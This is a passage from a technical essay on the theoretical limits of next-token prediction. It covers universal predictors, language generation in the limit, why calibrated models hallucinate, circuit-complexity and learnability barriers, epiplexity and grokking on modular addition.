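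Legg (2006) shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that every predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as itself. The program for this diagonal sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that flip its answers. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore take up about n bits itself. A simple predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences. For instance, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and then continues with zeros, a predictor that always guesses zero will be right on every digit after the first million.

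A predictor of roughly n bits is also enough. In Legg's construction, the predictor has a built-in number h, which is how many of the programs up to n bits long will keep printing forever. It runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed enough symbols, then picks one of those h outputs that agrees with the data so far and copies its next symbol. Eventually only the right sequence still agrees with the data. The predictor's extra length is used to store h, which takes about n bits to write down and can't be learned from any amount of data.

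Legg also proves that the sequences requiring complicated predictors are extremely slow to compute. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol within 2^n steps, for all large n. At the hundredth symbol this limit is about 10^30 steps, and it doubles with every further symbol, so any sequence a real machine could print falls well within it. The predictor tries every program up to the length of the data, which makes it too slow to use, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation required.

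Legg also proves a Gödel-style theorem. Above a certain complexity n, probably around 1,000 bits, there are predictors that learn all sequences of that complexity, but it is impossible to prove that any particular predictor does. The most general predictors would then have to come from experiment.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory offers much guidance to people who build learning systems. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change every K(ν) by up to some constant. Hutter is willing to call a constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30. But a constant of 2^30 bits, slightly over a billion, would double the allowance in the example above. Sterkenburg also shows that for any computable predictor, some choice of language and computation limit makes it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. We therefore learn almost nothing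 about a large language model when it is described as such an approximation. I think this is a sound objection to the description, but it doesn't affect the bound, which holds for any fixed language.

### Learning in the limit, at no particular speed

Some learners that a computer can easily run also approach the best possible predictions as they see more data. This holds even if the source isn't computable, as long as each example is an independent draw from the same source. Statisticians call a learner universally consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest achievable one for every such source. Stone's *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977) gave the first proof that such learners exist.

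The k-nearest-neighbour rule finds the k past examples most similar to the new case and takes a majority vote. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows why k has to grow. In its example, the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the question, so always answering "yes" gives an error rate of 10%. A learner that copies the single nearest example is wrong whenever that example's answer differs from the right one, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, however many examples it has. A vote among 100 neighbours almost always comes out as "yes", so its error rate is close to 10%. If k grows without limit but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the data, the error rate approaches the minimum for every source.

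The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and no theorem that covers every source could. A source might consist of ten million equally common yes-or-no questions with unrelated answers. After a million examples, at least nine million questions are still new to the learner. It can only guess at those, so it gets about 45% of all questions wrong, while a perfect predictor would get none wrong. A source with ten billion such questions would lead to the same error rate after a billion examples. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) cites the stronger result that for any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a source on which the learner improves more slowly.

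Text also breaks the assumption of independent examples, because each sentence depends on the ones before it. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) constructs a process with dependent data on which the nearest-neighbour rule is not universally consistent, and notes that similar constructions exist for most learning methods in common use. Universal consistency is weak evidence about language models. It shows that a simple rule can learn completely in the limit, but a rule with this property can still be useless after training on everything people have ever written.

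### Valid sentences from an unidentified language

People who use a language model seldom need its exact probabilities and often just want a new, correct sentence. In the 1960s Mark Gold studied the harder problem of working out exactly which language a set of examples comes from. A language here is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An opponent picks one language from a list that the learner knows and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right. Gold called this identification in the limit.

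Every language in the following family contains "1 sheep", "2 sheep", "3 sheep" and so on without end. Language 1 also has "grandmother" and "great-grandmother". Language 2 adds "great-great-grandmother", and each later language allows one more "great". A final language, the unlimited one, allows any number of them.

The opponent can defeat any learner on this list of languages. It starts by revealing phrases from Language 1 until the learner names Language 1. If the learner never does, the opponent keeps revealing phrases from Language 1, and the learner has failed on that language. Otherwise, the opponent reveals "great-great-grandmother" and continues with Language 2 until the learner names that, then moves on to each later language in the same way. A learner that names each language in turn never stops changing its answer. Meanwhile, the opponent can reveal every phrase of the unlimited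 language, so the learner fails on that language. Gold proved that identification is impossible even for fairly simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families allow it, which few do.

Producing new phrases is much easier, because a learner can say "5,817 sheep" without knowing anything about grandmothers. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that a learner can do something similar for any list of infinite languages, even an infinitely long one. From some point on, their algorithm produces only valid strings that the opponent hasn't revealed. It only needs a way to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list, and it doesn't use probabilities.

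If the unlimited language comes first on the list and the true one is Language 3, a learner can fail by staying with the first language that fits the examples. The unlimited language fits every example, so the learner never abandons it and may keep producing phrases with seven "greats".

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner instead looks for what they call critical languages. A critical language fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step t, the learner considers the first t languages and generates from the last critical one. If the unlimited language comes first and Language 3 is true, the learner may start by producing too many "greats". Seeing "great-great-great-grandmother" rules out Languages 1 and 2. Language 3 still fits and lies inside the unlimited language, so it is critical, and the learner generates from it once it has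 reached it on the list. Language 4 also fits but doesn't lie inside Language 3, so the learner ignores it.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. Any language listed before the true one that lacks some true string eventually stops fitting, when the opponent reveals that string. The earlier languages that still fit all contain the true language, so the true language becomes critical and stays critical. Every critical language after it lies inside it, so generating from the last one is safe. If the unlimited language is the true one, the learner moves from Language 5 to Language 6 to Language 7 without ever settling on one, but every string it generates is still valid.

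The learner can never detect when it has become reliable. For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a fixed number of examples, known in advance, is enough to generate valid strings from then on. No fixed number is enough to identify the language. For example, if one language contains all strings and another only those of even length, the opponent can reveal any number of even-length strings, which fit both languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend the main theorem to prompts, provided that every language on the list has arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt.

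So a learner can produce valid output without recovering the source, even when an opponent chooses the examples. But the theorem assumes that every example is valid, which is untrue of web text, and it doesn't show how to choose a string that answers someone's question.

A learner that talks only about sheep fully succeeds under this definition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may produce an ever narrower part of the language, and asked whether this was unavoidable. Requiring full breadth brings back Gold's difficulty. If a learner could eventually produce every unseen phrase of the true language and no others, someone able to check what it can produce could work out how many "greats" the language allows and so identify it. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025), proved that a wide class of generators can combine validity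 with full breadth only where identification is possible.

In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei constructed a learner that eventually makes no errors and still produces a positive fraction of the language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. Later that year they showed that a learner can guarantee a fraction of one half. No learner can guarantee more, because an opponent who always reveals the earliest unused string gets to at least half of the strings first. Avoiding errors therefore requires giving up much less breadth than the first algorithm suggested, at least for a learner with no limit on time or examples.

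### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Predicting well can force a learner trained on a finite amount of text to produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The proof begins with Alan Turing and I. J. Good's method for estimating how much of a source remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training text give a person's birthday that the text mentions only once, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave.

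A model that is calibrated over whole statements must give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that it hasn't seen. If it gave them less, it would be overconfident about the ones it had seen. But nothing in the training text indicates which unseen statements are true, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are false. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. About one in five of the birthday statements the model generates will be wrong, even if every statement in its training text was correct.

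Unlimited computation wouldn't help, because the missing birthdays can't be derived from the text. A perfect predictor of an error-free source would state no falsehoods, but the theorem concerns the best predictions available from limited data. More data removes the problem for facts that recur, but any source that keeps introducing new people will keep supplying birthdays that appear only once.

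Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of all kinds by comparing writing with checking. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of false ones. A checker receives a valid statement from the source half the time and a random false one the other half, and has to say which it is. Any language model can serve as a checker if we accept the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The rate at which the model generates false statements then satisfies

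$$\text{false outputs}\;\ge\;2\times\text{checking errors}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the accepted statements together and the probability that the source gives them.

This follows from the checker's two kinds of mistake. The checker accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts many false statements, the model often generates them. If the checker often rejects valid statements, the source puts a lot of probability on statements below that threshold. The model must put the same amount there, to within δ, but valid statements below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, so the rest goes to false ones. Training on log loss tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

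For birthdays the model has never seen, no checker can do better than chance, so the checking error is 50%. With one true date and 364 false ones, the bound is 1 − 1/364 − δ, so almost every date the model gives must be wrong. Where checking is easy, as with spelling, the bound allows an error rate close to zero.

Neither theorem rules out a system that never states a falsehood. It could answer only questions it has looked up and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Such a system would predict ordinary text worse, because ordinary writers do state birthdays, but most users would prefer it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how tests are scored. Usually, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score. If a wrong answer lost 9 points and a right one gained 1, guessing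 would improve the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure.

### Whether there is a ceiling on reliability

Majumdar, in the single-author preprint of July 2026 mentioned earlier, proposes a limit that would apply to every model at any scale. Let X be the prompt and Y the target text, meaning the particular answer that the model's output is to match. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

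$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces it. A model's reliability is the same ratio with the model's output in place of X. The proof uses a standard result known as the data processing inequality. The model sees only the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the target than the prompt does.

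The mathematics is sound, but it limits only the ability to reproduce one target. For example, suppose a translator receives one of 1,000 equally likely sentences, each with ten equally good translations, and the target is one of those ten chosen at random. The prompt provides log2(1,000) of the log2(10,000) bits needed to identify the target, so the ceiling is 3/4. A model that always gives one of the ten good translations is already translating as well as possible. With a million possible sentences instead of 1,000, the ceiling rises to 6/7, even though the sentences are no easier to translate.

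High reliability in this sense doesn't guarantee quality either. A model that answers every true-or-false question with the opposite of the truth has a reliability of 1, because its outputs determine the right answers exactly.

Majumdar deals with part of this by counting an output as a success if it falls within a set tolerance of the target. His lower bound on the failure rate then subtracts the logarithm of the number of targets one output can satisfy. If the tolerance in the translation example covers all ten good versions, the bound falls below zero and no longer limits the failure rate. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for fully specified code is 1 if any program that passes the tests counts as a success.

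Majumdar expects a permanent shortfall in creative writing. As evidence, he reports that the best scores on most writing benchmarks are well below the maximum and that the leading models' scores are close together. The scores might also be close because models trained in similar ways on similar text share the same weaknesses. And if a reader would enjoy any of a hundred different endings to a story, the ending is very hard to predict, but it is easier to write one that the reader will like.

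## Theorems for learners with limited computation

A short program can print sequences that nobody knows how to predict with any realistic amount of computation. Such a program, called a pseudorandom generator, takes a short random string (the seed) and stretches it into a much longer one. The generator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from coin flips. "Efficient" here means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no efficient predictor, after seeing part of the output, can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time.

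Suppose a generator produces a billion bits from a 256-bit seed. A predictor with unlimited computation can run the generator on all 2^256 seeds and discard every seed whose output disagrees with the bits so far. After slightly more than 256 bits, only the right seed remains, and the predictor makes no further errors. Its total loss is about 256 bits, compared with almost a billion bits for an efficient predictor.

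Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove this by turning a good predictor into a test. Take any efficient model that assigns probabilities to strings of n bits. The test accepts a string if the model would compress it by at least t bits, which means giving it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n strings can pass, so coin flips pass with a probability of at most 2^−t. The generator's output must pass almost as rarely, to within some tiny ε, or the test would expose it. Adding up these probabilities limits the model's average saving:

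$$\text{bits saved}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(2^{-t}+\varepsilon\right)\;\le\;1+n\varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which is true only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers have tried for decades to break the leading candidates without success, but nobody has proved that any function has this property. If every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then no such function exists.

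Suppose a web page contains 1,000 decimal digits from a pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed. Any practical model would have a total loss of about 3,322 bits on these digits, although their true entropy is at most 256 bits. A scaling curve fitted to such pages would therefore level off far above the true entropy.

Networks also fail at tasks much easier than breaking ciphers, for reasons that more data alone does not fix. A network may be unable to compute the answer at all, training may not find parameters that compute it, or the network may have too few parameters.

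### Answers that a network cannot compute in one pass

A transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, however hard the next one is to predict. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that everything it can compute this way belongs to a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, but the circuit's depth, the length of the longest path through it, must stay fixed. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have only about as many digits as it takes to write down the input's length. Majority gates can add and multiply numbers of that size in a fixed depth, so a circuit can carry out each layer of the network with a fixed number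 of levels of gates.

TC0 includes problems such as multiplying and sorting, but probably not keeping track of five cups while someone swaps them. A theorem that David Barrington published in the 1980s shows that this puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, any transformer that has to answer immediately will make mistakes beyond some number of swaps, and adding layers can only raise that number.

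The transformer can solve the puzzle if it writes down where the cups are after every swap, because it then has to work out only one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that such written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the cups. If it can grow as any power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slightly generalised form of the network's normalisation, the operation that rescales its internal numbers.

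Written steps are more useful for getting an answer from a model than for predicting text. If a book gives the list of swaps and then the final position, the next token after the list is the final position, so a model that starts writing out the steps has predicted the book badly. To use the steps for prediction, the model would need to work through them privately before giving its probabilities, and ordinary pretraining doesn't provide for that.

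### Answers that training cannot find

Parity is the standard example of a task that a small network can perform but can hardly learn. Someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of 100 bits. The right answer is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that has the chosen positions built in only has to count the 1s at those positions and check whether the total is odd, which is well within TC0.

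Training has to find those positions from examples. A guess that includes all but one of the chosen positions gives the right answer exactly half the time, the same as a coin flip. Its score doesn't show that it was nearly right, so training gets no indication of how to improve it.

Michael Kearns turned this into a theorem in the 1990s. In his model, the learner can only query the average of a chosen function over all the examples, and each answer has a small error. Gradient descent, the method used to train networks, works in much the same way, because each step uses an average, over many examples, of how the loss would respond to a small change in the parameters. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if the error is τ, then for any one query at most 1/τ² of them give an answer detectably different from the one random labels would give.

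For 100 bits there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible parities. If the answer to each question can be off by one in a thousand, each question rules out at most a million parities, so the learner needs about 10^24 questions.

A different method solves the problem almost instantly by treating each example as an equation in which some unknowns add up to an odd or an even number. Slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns, and storing the equations takes about 100 × 100 bits of memory. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of unknowns needs exponentially many examples. Finzi and colleagues cite this result as an example of how limited resources change what is learnable. For 100 unknowns, any modern network has more than enough memory, so its difficulty comes from how it learns.

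Kearns's theorem doesn't cover every form of gradient descent. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that a specially built network, trained on one example at a time with precise arithmetic, can carry out any efficient learning method, but nobody trains language models that way. I think the more important caveat is that parity is a worst case. Most difficult things that people write about leave partial clues, so a half-right idea predicts better than none.

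Written steps can remove this obstacle too. Suppose each example also gives the running answer after every position. If position 37 is one of the chosen ones, the running answer changes there whenever the bit is 1, and if position 37 is not chosen, the running answer never changes there. A learner can then work out whether each position is chosen separately from the others, using only a few examples.

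Eran Malach generalised this in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). For any function that a computer can compute efficiently, there is a set of examples with written steps from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn it. A linear predictor adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. It can't tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, but it can in two steps, by first writing a token c that is 1 when a + b exceeds 1.5, and then a token that is 1 when a + b − 2c exceeds 0.5. Any computation breaks down into small operations like these. Because the examples contain the right value at every step, the predictor only has to learn these operations, each of which is easy, rather than the whole function at once.

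Malach's theorem assumes that the training text contains the right steps, but people leave out most of their steps when they write. The result is therefore strong evidence that the prediction objective and a simple network can be enough, but weak evidence that web text is the right training data.

### Too few parameters

A vocabulary of ω tokens needs ω − 1 numbers to specify the probabilities after one context, because the last one follows from the others. If the probabilities after n different contexts have nothing to do with each other, that makes n(ω − 1) numbers. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, proved that a network with k parameters can match arbitrary probabilities for at most

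$$n=\frac{k}{\omega-1}$$

contexts. They assume that the output depends smoothly on the parameters. If the probabilities are frequencies counted in a finite text, the limit is about twice as high.

With OLMo 2's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, a network with 7 billion parameters could store exact, unrelated probabilities for about 70,000 contexts. An ordinary book has more contexts than that. This supports Branwen's argument that storing examples eventually stops helping, at least when the storage is exact. The theorem does not limit how well a network can predict a source that has rules.

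The same work shows that a single-layer transformer reaches this capacity up to a constant factor. Its attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, only has to map each distinct context to a distinct number, and the rest of the network fits a curve through those numbers. A plain weighted average of the tokens can do this mapping equally well, so capacity for arbitrary facts is no reason to prefer attention.

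A network that is too small can have almost the same loss on new text as on its training text and still be far from the true probabilities on both. A small difference between the two losses therefore doesn't show that a network has avoided these limits. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) bounds this difference without assuming that the network can represent the source.

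### Structure and randomness for a bounded observer

Shannon's entropy ignores how much computation the observer has. Finzi and colleagues propose two quantities that depend on it.

Let X be a whole data set. Consider every program P that can assign it a probability within T steps, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the program and the data compressed with its help:

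$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\ \text{within}\ T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

The length of the winning program, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The length of the compressed data is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to the observer.

Suppose a rule of grammar adds a million bits to a program and saves 0.01 bits per token. On a billion tokens it saves 10 million bits, so the best program includes it. On 50 million tokens it saves only half a million bits, so leaving it out gives a shorter description. This is why epiplexity usually grows with the data set.

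Coin flips have maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives each bit a probability of one half. A repeating string has little of either. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks like coin flips to any efficient observer, and Finzi and colleagues prove that its epiplexity is close to a constant. They also prove that high-epiplexity data exist, but this result is much weaker, because it guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length and gives no example. The evidence that real data contain a lot of structure comes from measurement.

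### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use trained networks. They measure program length from the training process rather than from the size of the parameter file, because a huge network trained on three sentences has a large file but has learned almost nothing.

The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If you send the training text to someone who trains an identical network as it arrives, each token takes as many bits as its log loss at that moment, and the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained network. Sending the text to someone who already had the trained network would take the final loss on every token. The difference between the two totals is roughly the amount of information in the trained network. If the loss averages 4 bits per token over the first billion tokens and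 3.2 over the second, and ends at 3, the estimate is 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not rigorous. The estimate subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference needn't be an upper limit on anything. A program of that length also might not be able to run within the time allowed.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) developed a sounder method in *Requential Coding*. The sender and receiver share a "student" network and a source of random numbers, so both can generate the same list of candidate texts. The sender also has a "teacher" network trained on real data. The sender selects candidates so that the selections follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only the selected candidate's position in the list. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is close to zero when the two networks assign similar probabilities. Both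 copies of the student then train on that text, and the process repeats. Together, the transmitted positions are a valid description of the trained student, and random detail in the data doesn't lengthen it.

The two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order, although the loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger. The sounder method is still limited, because it measures the student and not the teacher, and its total can never fall, even when the student forgets something. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a later paper, notes that neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal that could steer training from one batch of data to the next.

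With 5 billion tokens of each kind of data, Qiu and colleagues found little structure in random or repeating strings, much more in images and the most in text. Finzi and colleagues had also found more structure in text than in images, with chess games in between. Over 99% of the information in their small images was random pixel detail. The greater structure in text may explain why pretraining on text has helped with a wider range of other tasks than pretraining on images, though many other differences between text and images could too.

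Combining the loss-curve estimate with a Chinchilla-style scaling law gives a formula for the structure available with unlimited computation in a data set of D tokens:

$$S_\infty=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{\,1-\beta}$$

where β is the exponent with which loss falls as data grow, and D₀ is a fitted constant. If β is 0.3, ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure. The amount per token shrinks towards zero, but the total never stops growing. On this account no finite amount of text would teach a model everything about the source, even as its average loss came arbitrarily close to the floor. That conclusion depends on the fitted law holding far beyond the data behind it.

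### Three simple rules and a change of order

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules, and each takes 8 bits to specify. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. An observer with enough computation has no loss on any of the rules, because it can run them.

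Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out and, if the ends of the row join, the pattern has just moved 48 places. The network learned this quickly, leaving little entropy and little epiplexity. Rule 30 produces patterns so irregular that the network made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, shapes form that travel and collide in regular ways. The loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The amount the network could learn therefore varied widely even though the three programs were the same length. The result for rule 30 applies only to the networks and budgets tested, and doesn't prove that no efficient method exists.

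The order of the data can also change a bounded observer's total loss, as it did with the hashed passwords. Finzi and colleagues prove this for any one-way scrambling of random bits, although the guaranteed gap is small, growing somewhat faster than the logarithm of the length. In an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, a transformer's loss reached the true entropy when the model predicted the result from the starting row, but stayed above it when the model predicted the starting row from the result.

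Another experiment used chess. One set of models saw the moves of each game followed by the final position of the board, and another saw the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the models have to infer how the game went, whereas the final position follows mechanically from the moves. It gave a higher loss and higher epiplexity, except at small compute budgets, where the two orders didn't differ. After further training, both sets of models did equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the second order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

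So a model can predict its training data less well and still have learned more that is useful for other tasks. This is only one experiment on one game, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures structure whether or not it is relevant to a later task. But the experiment does show that comparing losses across two framings of the same data can be misleading.

### Learning more than the generating program contains

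A model with limited computation can learn more from the output of a simple process than the process itself, for the same reason that some text is harder to predict than to write. With unlimited computation, there would be essentially nothing to learn beyond that process.

Finzi and colleagues tested this by hiding part of the input. A program ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 random bits, then printed the result and the starting row without its first h bits. The program only runs the rule forwards, but a model that predicts the result one cell at a time has to work out what the hidden bits could have been from the cells it has seen. The loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation this took grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network were checking all 2^h possibilities. As long as h was small enough for the network to succeed, hiding more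 bits raised the epiplexity.

An easier version used sequences built from eight symbols, with a table giving the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The networks saw part of the table, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table. To predict as well as possible, they had to use the visible entries and estimate the missing ones by counting what had followed each symbol. They learned to use the table first and to estimate later, and eventually reached the loss that requires both, although the program that generated the sequences does no estimation. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

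A third experiment used rule 54 again to compare two kinds of model. One had to predict the final row directly, and the other could write out intermediate rows first. At low compute budgets the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose with computation, probably because it was learning more about how the travelling shapes behave. Past a certain budget the step-by-step model overtook it, and the total description length and the epiplexity both dropped suddenly, since a learner with enough computation to run the rule no longer needs to know how the shapes behave.

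The explanation in terms of shapes is an inference from the curves. Finzi and colleagues also think, but have not proved, that there is probably no general limit on how much more an observer with limited computation may have to learn than the generating program contains. If they are right, human authorship of the training text doesn't by itself limit what a model can learn from it. A model that cannot simulate a writer's brain may predict her writing better with concepts she never used. Those concepts may or may not be useful for anything else.

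### Output that passes every small test

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that minimising log loss yields a model whose output no test of limited size can reliably distinguish from real text, even if the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Each test receives the beginning of a real document followed by k more tokens, which come either from the document or from the model, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two cases, averaged over positions in real documents. The theorem covers every test that a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory) of up to ℓ units can compute in a limited time. For any ε, minimising the loss gives a model against which no such test has an advantage above ε.

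The proof shows that any successful test could improve the model. Suppose a test looks for bad grammar in stretches of 10 tokens, and flags 5% of the model's stretches and none of the real ones. Its advantage α is 0.05. Now multiply the probability of every flagged stretch by e^−α, about 0.95, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Cao and Vempala show that this kind of correction lowers the loss by at least

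$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}=\frac{0.05^2}{4\times 10}=0.0000625\ \text{nats per token}$$

A slightly larger network can contain both the old model and the correction. If the best network of that larger size is no better than the old model, the old model must already pass the test. The training procedure therefore compares two sizes and stops if the loss barely improves, which doesn't require knowing what the tests are. The loss starts at a finite level and can't go below zero, so large improvements can happen at only a limited number of sizes. If the starting size is picked at random from a wide enough range, two sizes are enough at least 90% of the time.

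The number of units the model needs grows as k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, and doesn't depend on the length of the documents. This is encouraging, since one might expect small errors to pile up over a long text. The assumptions are much less so. The theorem is about recurrent networks, not transformers. It takes for granted that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, which is exactly what fails for parity. And the bound on the model's running time contains the factor

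$$(k\,2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$$

For 10 tokens and an ε of 0.1, with the hidden constant set to 1, that is about 10^4010.

A theorem of this kind was bound to have a limitation like that, as Cao and Vempala's example of factoring shows. If factoring is as hard as people think, no efficient model can do it once the numbers are large enough. A small test can check the answer, so a model that passed all small tests would factor large numbers, and a model of moderate size could do that only by running for an enormous time. I read the theorem as showing that the objective is sound, because the loss can always be reduced further when a small test can detect a failure. It doesn't show that any real training run would achieve that reduction.

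A model can also pass small tests more easily than it can match probabilities directly. Cao and Vempala show that a reducible loss of δ nats per token keeps the advantage of any test on k tokens, however large the test, below √(kδ/2). For this bound to keep the advantage of every test on 100 tokens below 0.01, δ would have to be as low as 0.000002.

### What "completely" can mean on a budget

A natural definition for a bounded observer is that a predictor has learned a source completely when no other predictor with the same computational budget has a lower loss. The target then depends on the budget and on the order in which the data arrive. For example, the best description of the cellular automaton Rule 54 is much shorter for an observer that can run 48 steps than for one that can't. More computation can reveal structure in what had looked like noise, so reaching the target at one budget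 is little evidence of how close a predictor is to the target at the next.

It would also be very hard to know that a model predicts as well as any efficient program can. Someone would have to prove that no efficient program does better on the remaining digits, hashes and ciphertexts. Such a proof would settle whether secure pseudorandom generators exist, a question that has been open for decades. A flat loss curve can't replace the proof, because the loss is also flat when a network is failing to learn parity.

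Passing every efficient test is sometimes easier than matching the true probabilities. Suppose a page contains 1,000 pseudorandom digits, and a learner with limited computation prints 1,000 random digits in their place. Its loss is far above the true entropy, but no efficient test can distinguish its digits from pseudorandom ones. The learner can also fall short of the true probabilities when the page contains a large number followed by its factors. In that case, if it prints plausible but wrong factors, anyone can detect the error by multiplying them.

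## Experiments on tasks whose right answer is known

Researchers can calculate the reducible loss on artificial tasks when they wrote the data source themselves. Small networks have learned some of these tasks almost perfectly. On others, models predicted nearly every step correctly but did not recover the process that generated the data.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The two numbers being added determine the answer, so the irreducible loss is zero. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

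The network quickly memorised the training sums but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Someone who stopped training after 5,000 passes might have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network adds. It places each number on a circle, where adding two numbers means adding their angles. To add a and b, it gives each candidate answer c roughly the score

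$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the α's are fixed weights. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. One value of k would not be enough, because with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so its total score is much lower.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its answers became no better than guesses. When they removed the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before. Replacing the network's output with the formula alone cut the loss on new sums by about 80%, from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. Most of the network's tiny loss therefore seems to have come from parts outside the algorithm.

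This is very close to complete learning, and the network found a correct general method from less than a third of the cases. But the task is tiny and involves no chance, and the network can't take 113 as an input. The sudden improvement didn't occur without regularisation, which here penalised large parameters.

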